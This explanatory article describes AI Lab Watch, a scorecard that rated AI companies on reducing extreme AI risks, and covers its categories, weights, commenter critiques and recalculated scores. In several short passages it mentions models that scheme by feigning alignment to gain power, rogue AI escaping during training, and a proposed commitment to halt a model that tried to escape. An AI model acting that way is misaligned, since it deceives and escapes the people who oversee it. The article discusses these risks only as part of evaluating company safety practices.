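# How AI Lab Watch scored AI companies on safety: categories, weights and criteria

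## What was AI Lab Watch, and which companies did it rate?

AI Lab Watch was a website that scored leading AI companies on what they were doing to reduce extreme risks from AI, meaning risks on the scale of human extinction. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI governance, launched it with its first scorecard on 30 April 2024 and maintained it until September 2025. On 26 May 2025 he replaced that scorecard with a second, whose content he had redone from scratch, as he explained in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025). Each scorecard gave a company an overall percentage score and separate scores for different areas of safety work. In the second, readers could click on any row, column or cell to see the details behind the scores.

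Stein-Perlman had been following these companies for some time before he began to score them. In 2023 he posted reading lists of ideas for AI labs and for AI policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. That year he also wrote there about the labs' statements on governance and the safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had just published.

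In the launch announcement, *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he called the project "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people". He made it alone, except that friends gave advice and Michael Keenan did most of the web development. He described the site as a beta version and asked for help finding it an institutional home. He planned to keep it up to date regardless, but would use feedback to decide whether to keep spending most of his time on it or mostly drop it. Ben West, an early commenter, said people had been discussing such a site for a while, but nobody had been willing to go through the pain of making one.

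### From recommended actions to scores

In the July 2025 version of the front page of AI Lab Watch (2025), Stein-Perlman wrote that he was worried about future powerful AIs causing an existential catastrophe, and that he tracked what AI companies were doing about safety. The scorecard combined a collection of actions that companies can take to improve safety with public information on what they are doing.

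The actions became criteria, the individual practices for which a company earned points. Stein-Perlman grouped related criteria into categories, such as risk assessment, and gave each company a score from 0 to 100% in each category. Each criterion and category had a weight, its share of the total. A company's overall score was the weighted average of its category scores.

An exchange under the launch announcement illustrates what judging a criterion involved. A commenter cited a news report that only Google DeepMind had let the British government's AI safety institute try a model before release, and suggested tracking this. Stein-Perlman replied that he already had a related criterion, on giving third parties access to models to test for dangerous capabilities. He added that DeepMind should not get too much credit, because it seemed to have shared only a system with its safety training and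 safety filters in place. Testers of such a system learn what the filters let through, but rather little about what the model could do without them.

For most criteria, Stein-Perlman relied on what companies chose to publish, but he also sent some of them questions. *Questions for labs* lists most of those he sent to Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta in connection with the site. He tried to reach Microsoft but failed. After a week he had received one reply, from a person writing in a personal capacity who answered none of the questions. Later, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic sent corrections and clarified a couple of the company's policies, and Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's overall score from 45 to 48. At that point, no other company had sent him a substantive correction.

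Many of the criteria concern who holds a model and how other people can use it. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and are unrelated to the weights in the scoring. Anyone with a copy of the model weights can run the model, train it further and remove its safeguards. Some companies publish their model weights, as Meta has often done. Others keep the model weights on their own servers and offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive answers. The company can then filter requests, check who its customers are and cut off those who misuse the model. It cannot reliably do any of this once the model weights are public.

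A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example by assisting with a weapon or a cyberattack. On the front page, Stein-Perlman also asked for uplift experiments, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. When he asked companies whether they let outsiders evaluate their models before release, he specified that he meant experts in drawing out a model's capabilities "who have substantial independence", not just external red-teamers, people whom a company invites to attack its system.

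### The companies

The first scorecard covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. By July 2025, the second covered those five plus Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Stein-Perlman gave no rule for choosing the companies, either in the launch announcement or on the front page. At the launch he wrote that he had evaluated "some frontier labs", meaning companies that build the most capable general AI models. He listed adding more labs as one way the project could grow, but thought at the time that better presentation was more important. No explanation is on record for why xAI and DeepSeek were added or why other large developers were left out.

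The choice affects the scores because some of the criteria suit the leading companies better than others. After the launch, a commenter objected that the first scorecard's deployment criteria depended on whether a company already had particular countermeasures, such as checks on customers' identity. Those measures may not be worthwhile for a model that poses little risk, so a sensible company might lose points for lacking precautions it does not yet need. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw and that the deployment criteria mostly worked badly for companies behind the frontier, but he thought it moot for the time being because he did not expect it to change any company's score. His 2025 wording partly addresses the objection. Under the misuse category, companies should "prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse" and have safeguards in place once their models can enable catastrophic harm,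 so a company with weaker models can in principle earn those points by planning ahead.

Several people also disliked the word "lab" in the site's name. One said it suggests a small project, when the organisations are multibillion-dollar corporations. Stein-Perlman replied that his friends talked about "the labs", but that "company" would be more accurate for most audiences and he might change the term throughout the site. He kept the site's name, but on the 2025 front page he wrote "AI companies" in the descriptions of all seven categories.

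### The intended audience

Soon after the launch, a commenter called ixex pointed out that a scorecard can put pressure on companies only if enough people see it, and asked whether the project was meant to press the companies to improve or to help people already working on AI safety monitor them. Stein-Perlman answered that the original goal had involved getting attention, but that weeks before the launch he had realised he was "not on track" to get it. He had gone ahead without a sharp goal, largely to find out from readers whether to continue and what to aim for.

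Another commenter, Yanni Kyriacos, had proposed keeping the detailed site and adding a simple one that people would share, as an Australian animal-welfare group does with its ratings before elections. Stein-Perlman thought a version built for attention would need more than simplicity, and his own site met none of the other conditions he described. The criteria would need better justification and would have to be easier for more people to agree with, which meant less focus on existential risk. A credible organisation would have to produce the scorecard, or at least endorse and promote it. He also thought people whom outsiders would recognise as experts should do the scoring, ideally following a set process.

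Kyriacos and ixex both wanted Stein-Perlman to improve the site anyway. Ixex thought public attention was probably quite attainable if an institution hosted the project. Stein-Perlman replied that the work would take time from other things, and that the site would still get little public attention even if it got a thousand times more. He expected somebody better placed to fill the gap soon. Kyriacos asked whether that was inside information or wishful thinking, and got no answer in the thread.

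Something close to what he described now exists. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on an index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. A panel of AI academics and governance experts had graded eight companies by letter, using public material and survey responses from five of them. The institute was still issuing the index in the summer of 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, 2026). The index has an organisation and expert graders behind it, but it is harder to say whether its standards are more widely agreeable. The institute also published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, so some readers will not consider it a neutral judge. Six of the eight companies were also on Stein-Perlman's 2025 list. The other two were further Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba.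 The panel did not grade Microsoft.

AI Lab Watch remained a site for people who already cared about the subject. One early reader wrote that people worried about existential risk are often accused of favouring Anthropic because they have friends there. He thought the accusation had some merit, since many of them show only a shallow understanding when asked how Anthropic differs from OpenAI, and he thought a site that collected the concrete differences could correct that. Stein-Perlman came to describe the site in a similar way. When he introduced the second scorecard, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw it as a collection of information. The site looked more professional by then because Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, had designed it.

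### Pages outside the scorecard

The site also had a Resources section, which Stein-Perlman described as "not connected to the scorecard" when he announced its list of company commitments on AI Lab Watch at the end of May 2024. He considered that list the best page in the section. He used the announcement to set out what good commitments look like. For measures that are costly and do little good if only one company adopts them, he proposed a conditional promise: a company commits to act once it is assured that all the other frontier companies will too. He also named promises that no company had yet made, including to stop deploying a model that has demonstrably tried to escape and never to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar departing staff from criticising the company.

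Another page listed integrity incidents, such as broken promises and misleading statements. Stein-Perlman explained in AI Lab Watch's *New page* that he had wanted to compare the companies on integrity too, but gave up because he had little confidence in the overall judgments that he could justify to others. When a reader noticed how short the section on Google DeepMind was, he said this was slightly informative, but warned that he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and heard more about Anthropic. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic make more public commitments, which is good in itself but gives them more to break. He knew of no such incidents at xAI, leaving aside Musk's personal affairs, because the company never talked about safety, and he cautioned against inferring that it was trustworthy. Saying little about safety therefore kept a company's record of incidents clean but lowered its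 score on the scorecard, which was built from public information.

The companies' dealings with lawmakers also had their own page, and leaving them out of the scores was the more contentious decision. One commenter on *Questions for labs* argued that engagement with governments is among the most credible ways for a lab to show that it is committed to safety. He would call a company with a better influence on public policy more responsible than one with slightly better internal governance. A commenter from the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored California's AI safety bill SB 1047, also wanted the scores to count how companies acted on legislation. Stein-Perlman at first thought this too messy to judge, since a company might support a law in public and lobby in private only to fix its defects. He later called that reply misleading and concluded that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta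 had privately lobbied to make the European Union's AI Act worse. Even so, none of the seven categories of 2025 covers lobbying, so a company's overall score does not reflect it. His findings are on the unscored page and in his *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, which says that all the American frontier companies oppose strong regulation to varying degrees.

Alongside the second scorecard, he started a separate website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which examined the companies' dangerous-capability evaluations. In AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, he described it as approximately the only analysis of its kind he knew of. He also wrote a newsletter under the AI Lab Watch name. Its last issue was the September 2025 post on policy, according to the *AI Lab Watch* page of the newsletter directory Reletter, which listed twenty issues in June 2026.

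By then Stein-Perlman had changed his forum profile to "Researching donation opportunities. Previously: ailabwatch.org", and his posts from the last months of 2025 are about political donations and the taxation of gifts. No one appears to have taken over the site. Its scores stop in September 2025, so they don't cover what the companies have done since, including the fuller safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

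## How did the 2024 scorecard turn safety practices into points?

The first scorecard had separate scores for deployment, risk assessment, training, scalable alignment, security, internal governance, a company's alignment program and possibly others. A practice's effect on the overall score was limited to its share of its category's points multiplied by the category's weight. For example, a criterion worth 20% of a category that made up 10% of the total would be worth 2 points out of 100.

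One reader asked for a way to change the weights, for instance to make scalable alignment count for more, and Stein-Perlman put the numbers in a Google spreadsheet that people could copy. Some overall scores in it were one point higher than on the site, probably because the site rounded down. The launch discussions don't include the category weights or a full table of scores, so readers can't tell from them how much most criteria moved a company's total. According to those discussions, Microsoft got 1% for risk assessment, and OpenAI and Anthropic were the least bad of the five companies.

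Stein-Perlman wanted criteria that were "objectively evaluable" and relied little on judgments he could not explain to others. He said so when a commenter suggested a transparency category, which would cover whether a company publishes bad news about safety and tells the public enough to judge its safety culture. Stein-Perlman asked what a company could publish to show that its culture was adequate. The commenter suggested anonymous staff surveys, blog posts in which executives and employees disagree openly, and regular reports on how much computing power the safety teams had received. An outsider could check whether a company had published any of these, but would still have to judge whether its culture was good.

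Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the most detailed criticism of the scorecard, commenting as Dan H. He went through the categories in turn and concluded that the site was "a little too quirky and not ecumenical enough" to put social pressure on companies. He added that he was too busy that day to read replies. Stein-Perlman thanked him, disagreed with some of the facts, and said he would consider writing a full defence if readers took the comment to mean that the project was full of mistakes. He did not post one in the thread, so several of the objections went unanswered.

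### Deployment and open weights

The deployment category covered how companies let people use their models. A company met the first criterion if it kept its most powerful models private or offered them through an API or something similar. A company that published its model weights could still pass if it named a specific risk-assessment result that would make it stop doing so. Other criteria covered specific countermeasures, including enforcement against users who broke the rules and know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the banking term for verifying customers' identities before serving them.

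Hendrycks said he had expected a category named "deployment" to cover something like output filters, but it seemed to penalise companies for publishing model weights, which was "not clearly bad right now". He also thought the site was unfair to Meta. It said that Meta released all its model weights, when the company had held back many image and video models because of deepfakes. He quoted Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would decide whether to release after looking at what it and others observed and what it could mitigate. Hendrycks took this as evidence that Meta weighed costs and benefits. Zuckerberg's statement would probably not have satisfied the first criterion, though, because he named no result that would stop a release.

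Another commenter, who had given Stein-Perlman feedback before the launch, at first thought Hendrycks was wrong about this, then decided that he had found a bug. Under the first criterion, a company with a good policy for assessing risk could publish model weights and keep its points. But it would lose points on the later criteria, which no company can reliably meet once its weights are public.

The same commenter objected to demanding such countermeasures for models that pose little risk. He thought it was probably good to release Llama 3 70B, which Meta had just published, as long as the release was part of a sound overall policy, set no bad precedent and revealed no secrets about the model's architecture. He proposed giving companies the points for a credible plan to introduce the countermeasures once their models were powerful. But he suspected that any such scorecard would end up demanding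 specific countermeasures somewhat arbitrarily.

Stein-Perlman accepted that the criteria were flawed. He also noticed that the first criterion contradicted a statement elsewhere on his site that the criteria required keeping model weights private. He suggested replacing "use KYC" with a criterion that a company could meet by either carrying out the checks or saying or demonstrating that it was prepared to. A company that took the second option would also need to have set a level of capability or risk at which it would start the checks, and that level could not be too high.

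He acknowledged that a perfectly responsible company might make a risky release on purpose, because it believed that alarming people about AI would do more good than the release did harm. Perhaps such a company should get full points. But a scorecard that allowed for every such case would be harder to read, and he accepted that his had not yet found the best compromise.

A reply in the thread pointed out another problem, that the new wording let companies collect points "by just saying" they would do something. The commenter was firmest about security. He thought a company should have to show that its model weights are actually secure, and he could think of no fully convincing way for a company to demonstrate a capacity for security that it was not yet using. A server that withstood well-funded professional hackers would, in his view, be fairly good evidence, but only for part of what is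 needed. Stein-Perlman's stricter version asked companies to demonstrate that they could implement a measure and to have a good plan for doing so. He thought even this would sometimes ask too much, and that it can be difficult for a company that is ready to prove it.

Security and customer checks probably need different rules. A company that serves its models through an API can add identity checks just before it offers a more dangerous model, so a plan with a clear trigger is worth a lot. It cannot recover model weights after a theft, so a plan to secure them later is worth much less. The reworded criterion also adds little for a company that publishes its model weights. Such a company can promise customer checks above some level of risk only if it also promises to stop publishing at that level, which the first deployment criterion already covered.

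### Risk assessment and rogue AI

Companies earned points for assessing a model's risks before deploying it, for committing to do so, and for letting some third parties test it for dangerous capabilities. A company needs the results of these assessments and tests to decide which safeguards the model requires.

Hendrycks was surprised by Microsoft's 1% and did not see how the scores could be so low. The companies had all signed voluntary commitments to the White House that included assessing risks before deployment, and the president had told them in his executive order on AI to check for the same hazards.

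Signing a commitment is weak evidence that a company keeps it. Researchers who later scored the signatories on their public conduct gave OpenAI 83% and Apple 13%, and on five of the eight commitments at least one company scored zero. Microsoft's overall score of at least 60% doesn't show that the 1% was too harsh, because several of the eight commitments have nothing to do with testing for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft could have earned the 60% while doing little of what Stein-Perlman asked for.

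A commenter called Larks cited Politico's report on which companies had given the British institute early access. Stein-Perlman replied that he suspected Politico was wrong and that the companies had never committed to giving it. If he was right, a company that refused access broke no promise, but it still did not earn the points for third-party access.

Hendrycks's broader complaint was that the scorecard was mainly about rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control, even though the site's first sentence announced a focus on extreme risks. The risk-assessment criteria gave less priority to biological catastrophe than to scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while working to undermine safety measures and gain power. He thought the site should say up front that it treated loss of control as the main extreme risk, and should not present itself as a comprehensive safety tracker.

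He also argued that the scorecard was not especially good at tracking the risk of rogue AI. Many people who fear rogue AI think a model could well escape while the company is still training it, so he would have given half the priority to reducing risk during training. He would also have looked closely at companies' plans for using AI to automate AI research, which could make the technology improve very quickly. Stein-Perlman answered neither point in the thread. A single score for "extreme risks" misleads a reader who cares mostly about engineered pandemics, because a company can score well through work on a different danger.

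### Training and the alignment categories

Hendrycks objected to the scoring in the training category, where, by his reading, a company got twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight as for red teaming. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't check unaided, for instance by having other AI systems point out errors in an answer. Red teaming means attacking a model to find its failures so that the company can fix them, for example by trying to get it to give dangerous instructions.

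He thought this was backwards, because outsiders can assess red teaming. The oversight criterion did not require a company to use the technique on the large models it trained and deployed. He called the criterion "an EA vibes check", meaning that it rewarded companies for sharing the interests of the effective altruism movement. He added that companies can easily present work on building superintelligence as scalable oversight, so the points might reward them for making their models more capable.

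Red teaming mostly finds failures that people can recognise, so companies will need other methods if AI systems come to do work that no person can check. That is a case for valuing the research highly, but the points should reward methods that a company has applied to its main models. If a company can meet a criterion by employing a researcher, readers cannot use that criterion to judge whether its models are any safer.

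Hendrycks also thought the scorecard counted the same work three times, since a company that did scalable oversight research was likely to earn points under training, scalable alignment and the alignment program. Such overlap is not always a mistake, because if alignment research is worth, say, 15% of the total, the overall score is the same whether the points sit in one category or three. But readers may mistake three good category scores for three separate achievements, and the person setting the weights may not notice how much they add up to. Stein-Perlman never said what total he had intended.

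The alignment program category depended on what a company published, and Hendrycks accused the site of defining alignment research too narrowly. According to the site, other labs near the frontier published "basically no alignment research". Hendrycks pointed out that Meta had published dozens of papers that it called alignment, which seemed to him not so different from work like Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. He regarded such work as general capabilities research, but wrote that the forum's community seemed to think differently. He said that neither researchers' ties to effective altruism nor the word "alignment" in a title should decide what counted as alignment research, and that Stein-Perlman needed to explain where he drew the line.

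He also credited Meta with work on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and on making models robust to attack, and linked two papers from the previous month. Stein-Perlman gave no definition in reply, so readers cannot tell whether Meta's score in this category reflected a lack of research or a lack of the kind he valued.

### Security and internal governance

Hendrycks thought the security scores might be backwards, since the large technology companies have far more experience protecting their systems. He made a similar argument about internal governance, the category for the rules and structures that constrain a company's leaders. He wrote that old, large companies such as Google and Microsoft have many processes that stop an executive from acting alone, while the scorecard seemed to give a lot of weight to whether a company was a non-profit or a public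 benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against profit. He thought the main practical effect of that form was to make the company harder to sue. He also thought a shareholder lawsuit against Meta was unlikely to succeed in any case, because Zuckerberg has so much control over the company.

Hendrycks read the scorecard as giving 30% of the governance points for whistleblower policies and 20% for not using non-disparagement agreements, so a company that failed on both could score at most 50% in the category. He doubted that these practices deserved so much weight, partly because he recalled that California law already protects whistleblowers in many ways. He also asked why companies earned no points for having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee.

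Later events support Stein-Perlman's choice. Soon after the launch, news broke that OpenAI had bound departing staff to very restrictive non-disparagement terms. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has written that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after those revelations, and that the other companies had published none. Legal protection also tends to cover reports of illegal conduct, but a company can take serious risks with AI without breaking a law. The OpenAI case also shows a limit of scoring companies from public information, because a scorer cannot deduct points for an agreement that departing employees are keeping secret.

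The commenter Linch raised a different doubt under Stein-Perlman's launch announcement. He wondered how much to infer from a company's fairly reasonable actions, compared with the incentives created by its position in the industry. The scorecard rated OpenAI and Anthropic as the least bad, but he thought their incentives were really bad for safety because they depend on AI for their income. Google DeepMind belongs to a company with many other sources of revenue, and its staff hold shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, whose value did not depend mainly on AI in the short term. None of the governance criteria that Hendrycks described would capture this difference. It would also be strange to give points for it, since a company cannot easily change it.

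### Promises and practice

Hendrycks complained that the training category gave "lots of points" for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break. He thought nobody should trust such commitments and said it was odd to give so many points for lip service.

In the comments on the launch announcement, Hendrycks argued that the scorecard should give OpenAI credit for a pledge it made in July 2023. The company had announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and had pledged the effort 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", to be spent over four years. Hendrycks called this a hard commitment to safety. Stein-Perlman replied that the pledge was not huge, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured and was spread over four years. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, for example, it would have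 sixteen times as much in July 2027, and the whole pledge would equal just over 1% of that. He said it would be great if a company committed 20% of all its computing power to safety, and that even 5% would be nice.

Hendrycks answered with evidence about what OpenAI was doing. He had heard employees outside the team complain that the team had too much computing power while they had too little, and team members talked about their share as a strategic asset. He added that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder, had pushed for that share. This evidence is a better argument than the pledge itself, and it fits Hendrycks's distrust of promises. But it came from private conversations, while Stein-Perlman was judging the pledge from public information, which suggested that OpenAI could keep its word by doing very little.

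OpenAI soon disbanded the Superalignment team. A reader asked whether the company's alignment program score should now fall to zero, but nobody in the thread answered. In a later letter, OpenAI said the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that the company was still keeping it. This reading is hard to accept because the original announcement was about Superalignment. It also makes the pledge nearly impossible for outsiders to check, because a company can describe much of its work as safety.

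In his May 2024 post on commitments, on AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman advised companies that identify a good practice to adopt it, announce it and, where relevant, demonstrate that they are following it. He wanted the announcement partly because it draws attention to the practice. A promise can also be useful before a company has anything to demonstrate, because staff and outsiders can hold the company to it. That would justify giving some points for a promise, but fewer than for the practice, and deducting points if the company withdraws the promise.

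Companies have since withdrawn or weakened several of their safety commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Any points a 2024 scorecard gave for those commitments would now overstate what the companies do, so Hendrycks was right to want less credit given for them.

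### Conduct on legislation

Hendrycks was the commenter who wanted points for conduct on legislation. While backing SB 1047, his centre had noticed that some AI companies were much more antagonistic to the bill than others. He thought this probably distinguished good companies from bad ones better than the existing criteria did. A reader asked which companies he meant, but he did not answer in the thread. Stein-Perlman said that if somebody wrote a good account of the companies' policy advocacy, he would link to it and might defer to it.

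He was less interested in collecting the information himself at that stage. When a commenter on *Questions for labs* suggested asking the companies where they stood on government policy, he replied that he was not sure what listing such questions would achieve.

It would have been hard to write a criterion for this that met his own standard. He could easily have checked whether a company had publicly supported SB 1047, but giving points for that support would have required him to decide that the bill was good, which many people who worry about AI disputed. It would also have rewarded companies that praised a bill in public and lobbied against it in private, unless someone inside the company was willing to disclose the lobbying.

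## How did the 2025 scorecard weight its categories and compute a score?

The second scorecard showed each category's weight beside its scores, so readers could work out how much each category added to a company's total. In July 2025, the weights were 27% for risk assessment, 21% for scheming risk prevention, 14% for boosting safety research, 12% each for misuse prevention and preparation for extreme security, 8% for risk information sharing, and 6% for planning.

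Most of the criteria in these categories come from AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do*, a list of recommendations that Stein-Perlman published in October 2024. He called the post incomplete and gave few reasons for individual actions. He mostly chose actions that he thought a responsible company should take even if its competitors did not, because he judged the gain in safety to be worth some loss of competitiveness. He wrote that almost none of the list was original and thanked Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, for inspiring much of it.

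### What the categories asked of companies

Under risk assessment, a company should run dangerous-capability evaluations and uplift experiments, and prepare to check whether a model will behave well when the stakes are high. In the October post, Stein-Perlman also wanted companies to show their test results and deployment plans to outside auditors by the time AI could triple the pace of research and development. The auditors would publish an overall estimate of the risk.

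Tests can badly understate what a model can do. AI Lab Watch's June 2025 article *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* explains how much results depend on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, for example by giving it suitable tools. On one of Meta's cyberattack tests, scores rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers improved the elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts. The article also argues that companies should say what result would change their minds. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, but did not explain how it had concluded that they had not yet reached that point.

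*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* says that outside testers can improve a company's risk assessment, especially if they get the model without its filters. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* says that publishing the tests in enough detail lets other people run them and compare scores, but risks giving away dangerous information.

The scheming category was mainly about internal deployment (a company's use of its models for its own work), because an AI that helps develop other AIs needs access to computing power and model weights. If a company can't reliably prevent scheming, it should be ready to catch some scheming models and to use models safely even if they might be scheming.

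The "boosting safety research" category covered the research on extreme risks that a company does and publishes for other developers to use, as well as its help for outside researchers. *AI labs can boost external safety research* lists kinds of help such as mentoring, free API credits, early access to models and permission to fine-tune them (train them further). By that account, Anthropic had given some researchers $1,000 or more in credits and mentored others, but had given deep access to only one person.

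Misuse prevention covered models offered through an API. The October post suggested monitoring requests, blocking suspicious ones and perhaps training models to refuse. This was one of two recommendations that Stein-Perlman doubted were cost-effective, because he thought misuse had some good indirect effects. His later post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) gives more reasons for ranking misuse through an API below other dangers. He wrote that companies largely know how to prevent it and, in the worst case, can stop offering a model widely. A company's model also adds to the danger only if it is more helpful than the open, stolen or poorly guarded models people can already get.

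Extreme security means protecting model weights and code from the best state hackers, even when they make the theft a top priority. In October 2024, Stein-Perlman wanted companies to be able to switch to such security within about three months, but did not ask them to work under it yet. As an example of reasonable upper limits, he gave $10 billion to set it up, $10 billion a year to run it and a 75% slowdown in research. He suggested starting with work that AI will not be able to speed up much, such as building secure data centres. His main worry was that a thief could use a stolen model to develop better AI quickly, so the original developer could no longer slow down for safety without losing its lead.

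The risk information sharing category gave companies credit for telling others about incidents, risks and what their models can do, and for holding back some research that would make AI more capable. *Incident reporting for AI safety* recommends that labs report accidents and near misses to the appropriate state bodies and to other labs. It also warns against sharing information about an active security threat before it is fixed.

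In the Planning category, companies were supposed to assume that dangerous capabilities might appear soon and that making AI safe might be hard. In the October post, Stein-Perlman outlined the best plan he had heard, in which a company would build AI systems that could replace top human scientists and that people could trust with decisions about what to do next, before anyone built far more powerful ones. He assumed this might take five to ten years after AI first reached that level, so the company would also have to persuade the US government to stop others from racing ahead.

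### What changed from the first scorecard

The 2025 scorecard no longer scored internal governance, public statements, training, scalable alignment or the alignment program as separate categories, as it had in 2024. Alignment research now counted mainly under the category for boosting safety research, which removed most of the overlap that Hendrycks had called triple counting. The scorecard also added a category for scheming.

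Dropping internal governance is consistent with the October post, where Stein-Perlman listed it in a footnote among actions that were "less important or more speculative". The same footnote included avoiding non-disparagement agreements, which had earned governance points in 2024. He was also unsure about whistleblowing. He wrote that some ways of making it easier are costly and that the benefits are smaller at a more responsible company, so he did not confidently recommend that such a company adopt them on its own.

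Public statements were more prominent in the October post. Stein-Perlman wanted a company and its leaders to describe a plausible worst outcome from AI and say how likely they thought it was. The closest category in 2025 was risk information sharing, weighted at 8%, but its description doesn't mention leaders' statements.

The shift towards rewarding preparation follows another recommendation from October, that a company decide in advance what it will do when particular warning signs appear. He thought people who expect no such signs could agree to this kind of plan, because it would require little of them if they are right.

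The criteria changed so much that readers can't use the two scorecards to follow a company over time. Anthropic's drop from 48% to 27%, for example, doesn't mean it became less careful.

### Why some categories weighed more

AI Lab Watch said it based the weights of both categories and criteria on how important they currently are for safety and how much "signal" the criteria provide. A criterion provides a strong signal when outsiders can tell from public information which companies are doing well on it. If outsiders mostly have to guess, giving the criterion a large weight would make the ranking depend on those guesses.

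Security seems to have received a lower weight, despite its importance, because outsiders can learn little about it. In August 2025 Stein-Perlman wrote that security was more important and much harder than preventing misuse, yet both categories had a weight of 12%. He had explained elsewhere on AI Lab Watch that security is opaque, and that a company can't simply choose to demonstrate its level of security even if it wants to. He didn't say that this was why the weights were equal. Another possible explanation is the word "currently", since he thought strong security was not yet necessary. But he also thought that companies would need a couple of years to put it in place, so the preparation was already urgent.

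The low weight for planning may have a similar explanation. A company can publish an excellent plan and not follow it, and outsiders might not find out until too late. Risk assessment leaves much more evidence, because companies publish reports on their tests and outsiders can check the reasoning.

As a side effect, this method lowers the penalty for secrecy. A company that discloses nothing about its security can lose at most 12 points out of 100 for it, even if security deserves more weight than that.

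### Computing a company's score

Written out, the weighted average behind an overall score is:

overall score = sum of (category weight × category score)

For Anthropic, the scores of 15 September 2025 give:

0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 4 + 0.14 × 70 + 0.12 × 14 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14 = 28.2

The site showed this as 28%. For the first five categories, the table uses the September scores that Stein-Perlman published. The scores for risk information sharing and for planning are from July. Anthropic's scores in those two categories were the same in September, and the totals are based on the assumption that the other companies' scores hadn't changed either.

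| Category (weight) | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (27%) | 44 | 29 | 34 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention (21%) | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research (14%) | 70 | 52 | 35 | 25 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention (12%) | 14 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security (12%) | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
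| Risk information sharing (8%) | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning (6%) | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recalculated total | 28.2 | 20.5 | 18.4 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

Totals recalculated from the category scores don't always match the ones on the site. Meta's scores give 5.5, for example, but the site showed 5. The site displayed category scores as whole numbers, and this rounding alone can put a recalculated total off by up to half a point.

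Some heavily weighted categories had little influence on the ranking. Scheming counted for 21%, but the best and worst companies' scores in it were only six points apart, which changed the gap between their totals by about 1.3 points. Boosting safety research had a smaller weight but put Anthropic 9.8 points ahead of xAI. That category and risk assessment together supplied almost 22 of Anthropic's 28 points, while scheming, misuse, security and planning supplied fewer than four, despite making up 51% of the weight.

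### What moved between July and September

Anthropic's overall score rose from 27% to 28% between 13 July and 15 September. By the same recalculation, OpenAI and Meta each gained about one percentage point, xAI gained about one and a half, and Google DeepMind lost about half a point.

Some of the changes match what the companies announced that summer. Stein-Perlman wrote in late August that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, but that safeguards would prevent misuse. Anthropic said this first, in May, and the others followed in July and August. In his view, OpenAI published a reasonable outline of its safeguards and decent evidence that they worked, and its misuse score rose from 5% to 9%. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards, and its score stayed at 4%. xAI said that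 it had deployed filters, but not what they were or how well they worked, and its score rose from 0% to 1%.

The companies also made claims about security, but no company's security score changed, because the claims were about keeping out criminals and other non-state attackers and the category covered preparation for attacks by states. Anthropic was the only company that said it eventually wanted to protect its model weights from states, and Stein-Perlman did not think it was on track to do so in time.

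The changes in risk assessment are harder to explain, with Meta and xAI both rising from 1% to 6%. xAI's August statement about Grok 4's capabilities may explain its rise, since it had done no dangerous-capability evaluations when Stein-Perlman wrote *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* in May. He reported nothing similar from Meta. In the August post, he wrote that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing "basically nothing on safety".

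Scores for boosting safety research fell at four companies, with the largest drop at Google DeepMind, from 56% to 52%. Anthropic's score rose from 68% to 70%. A company's body of published research doesn't shrink, so he may have changed how he judged it or given more credit for recent work.

### How much the ranking depends on the weights

Stein-Perlman called the weights largely judgment calls, so other reasonable people would have chosen different ones. The alternatives below, which are not his, apply other weights to the scores in the table.

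If all seven categories count equally, the top three stay in the same order, with about 26% for Anthropic, 20% for Google DeepMind and 16% for OpenAI. xAI passes Meta, by 5.3% to 4.7%, because xAI's best category, risk information sharing, counts for about 14% instead of 8%.

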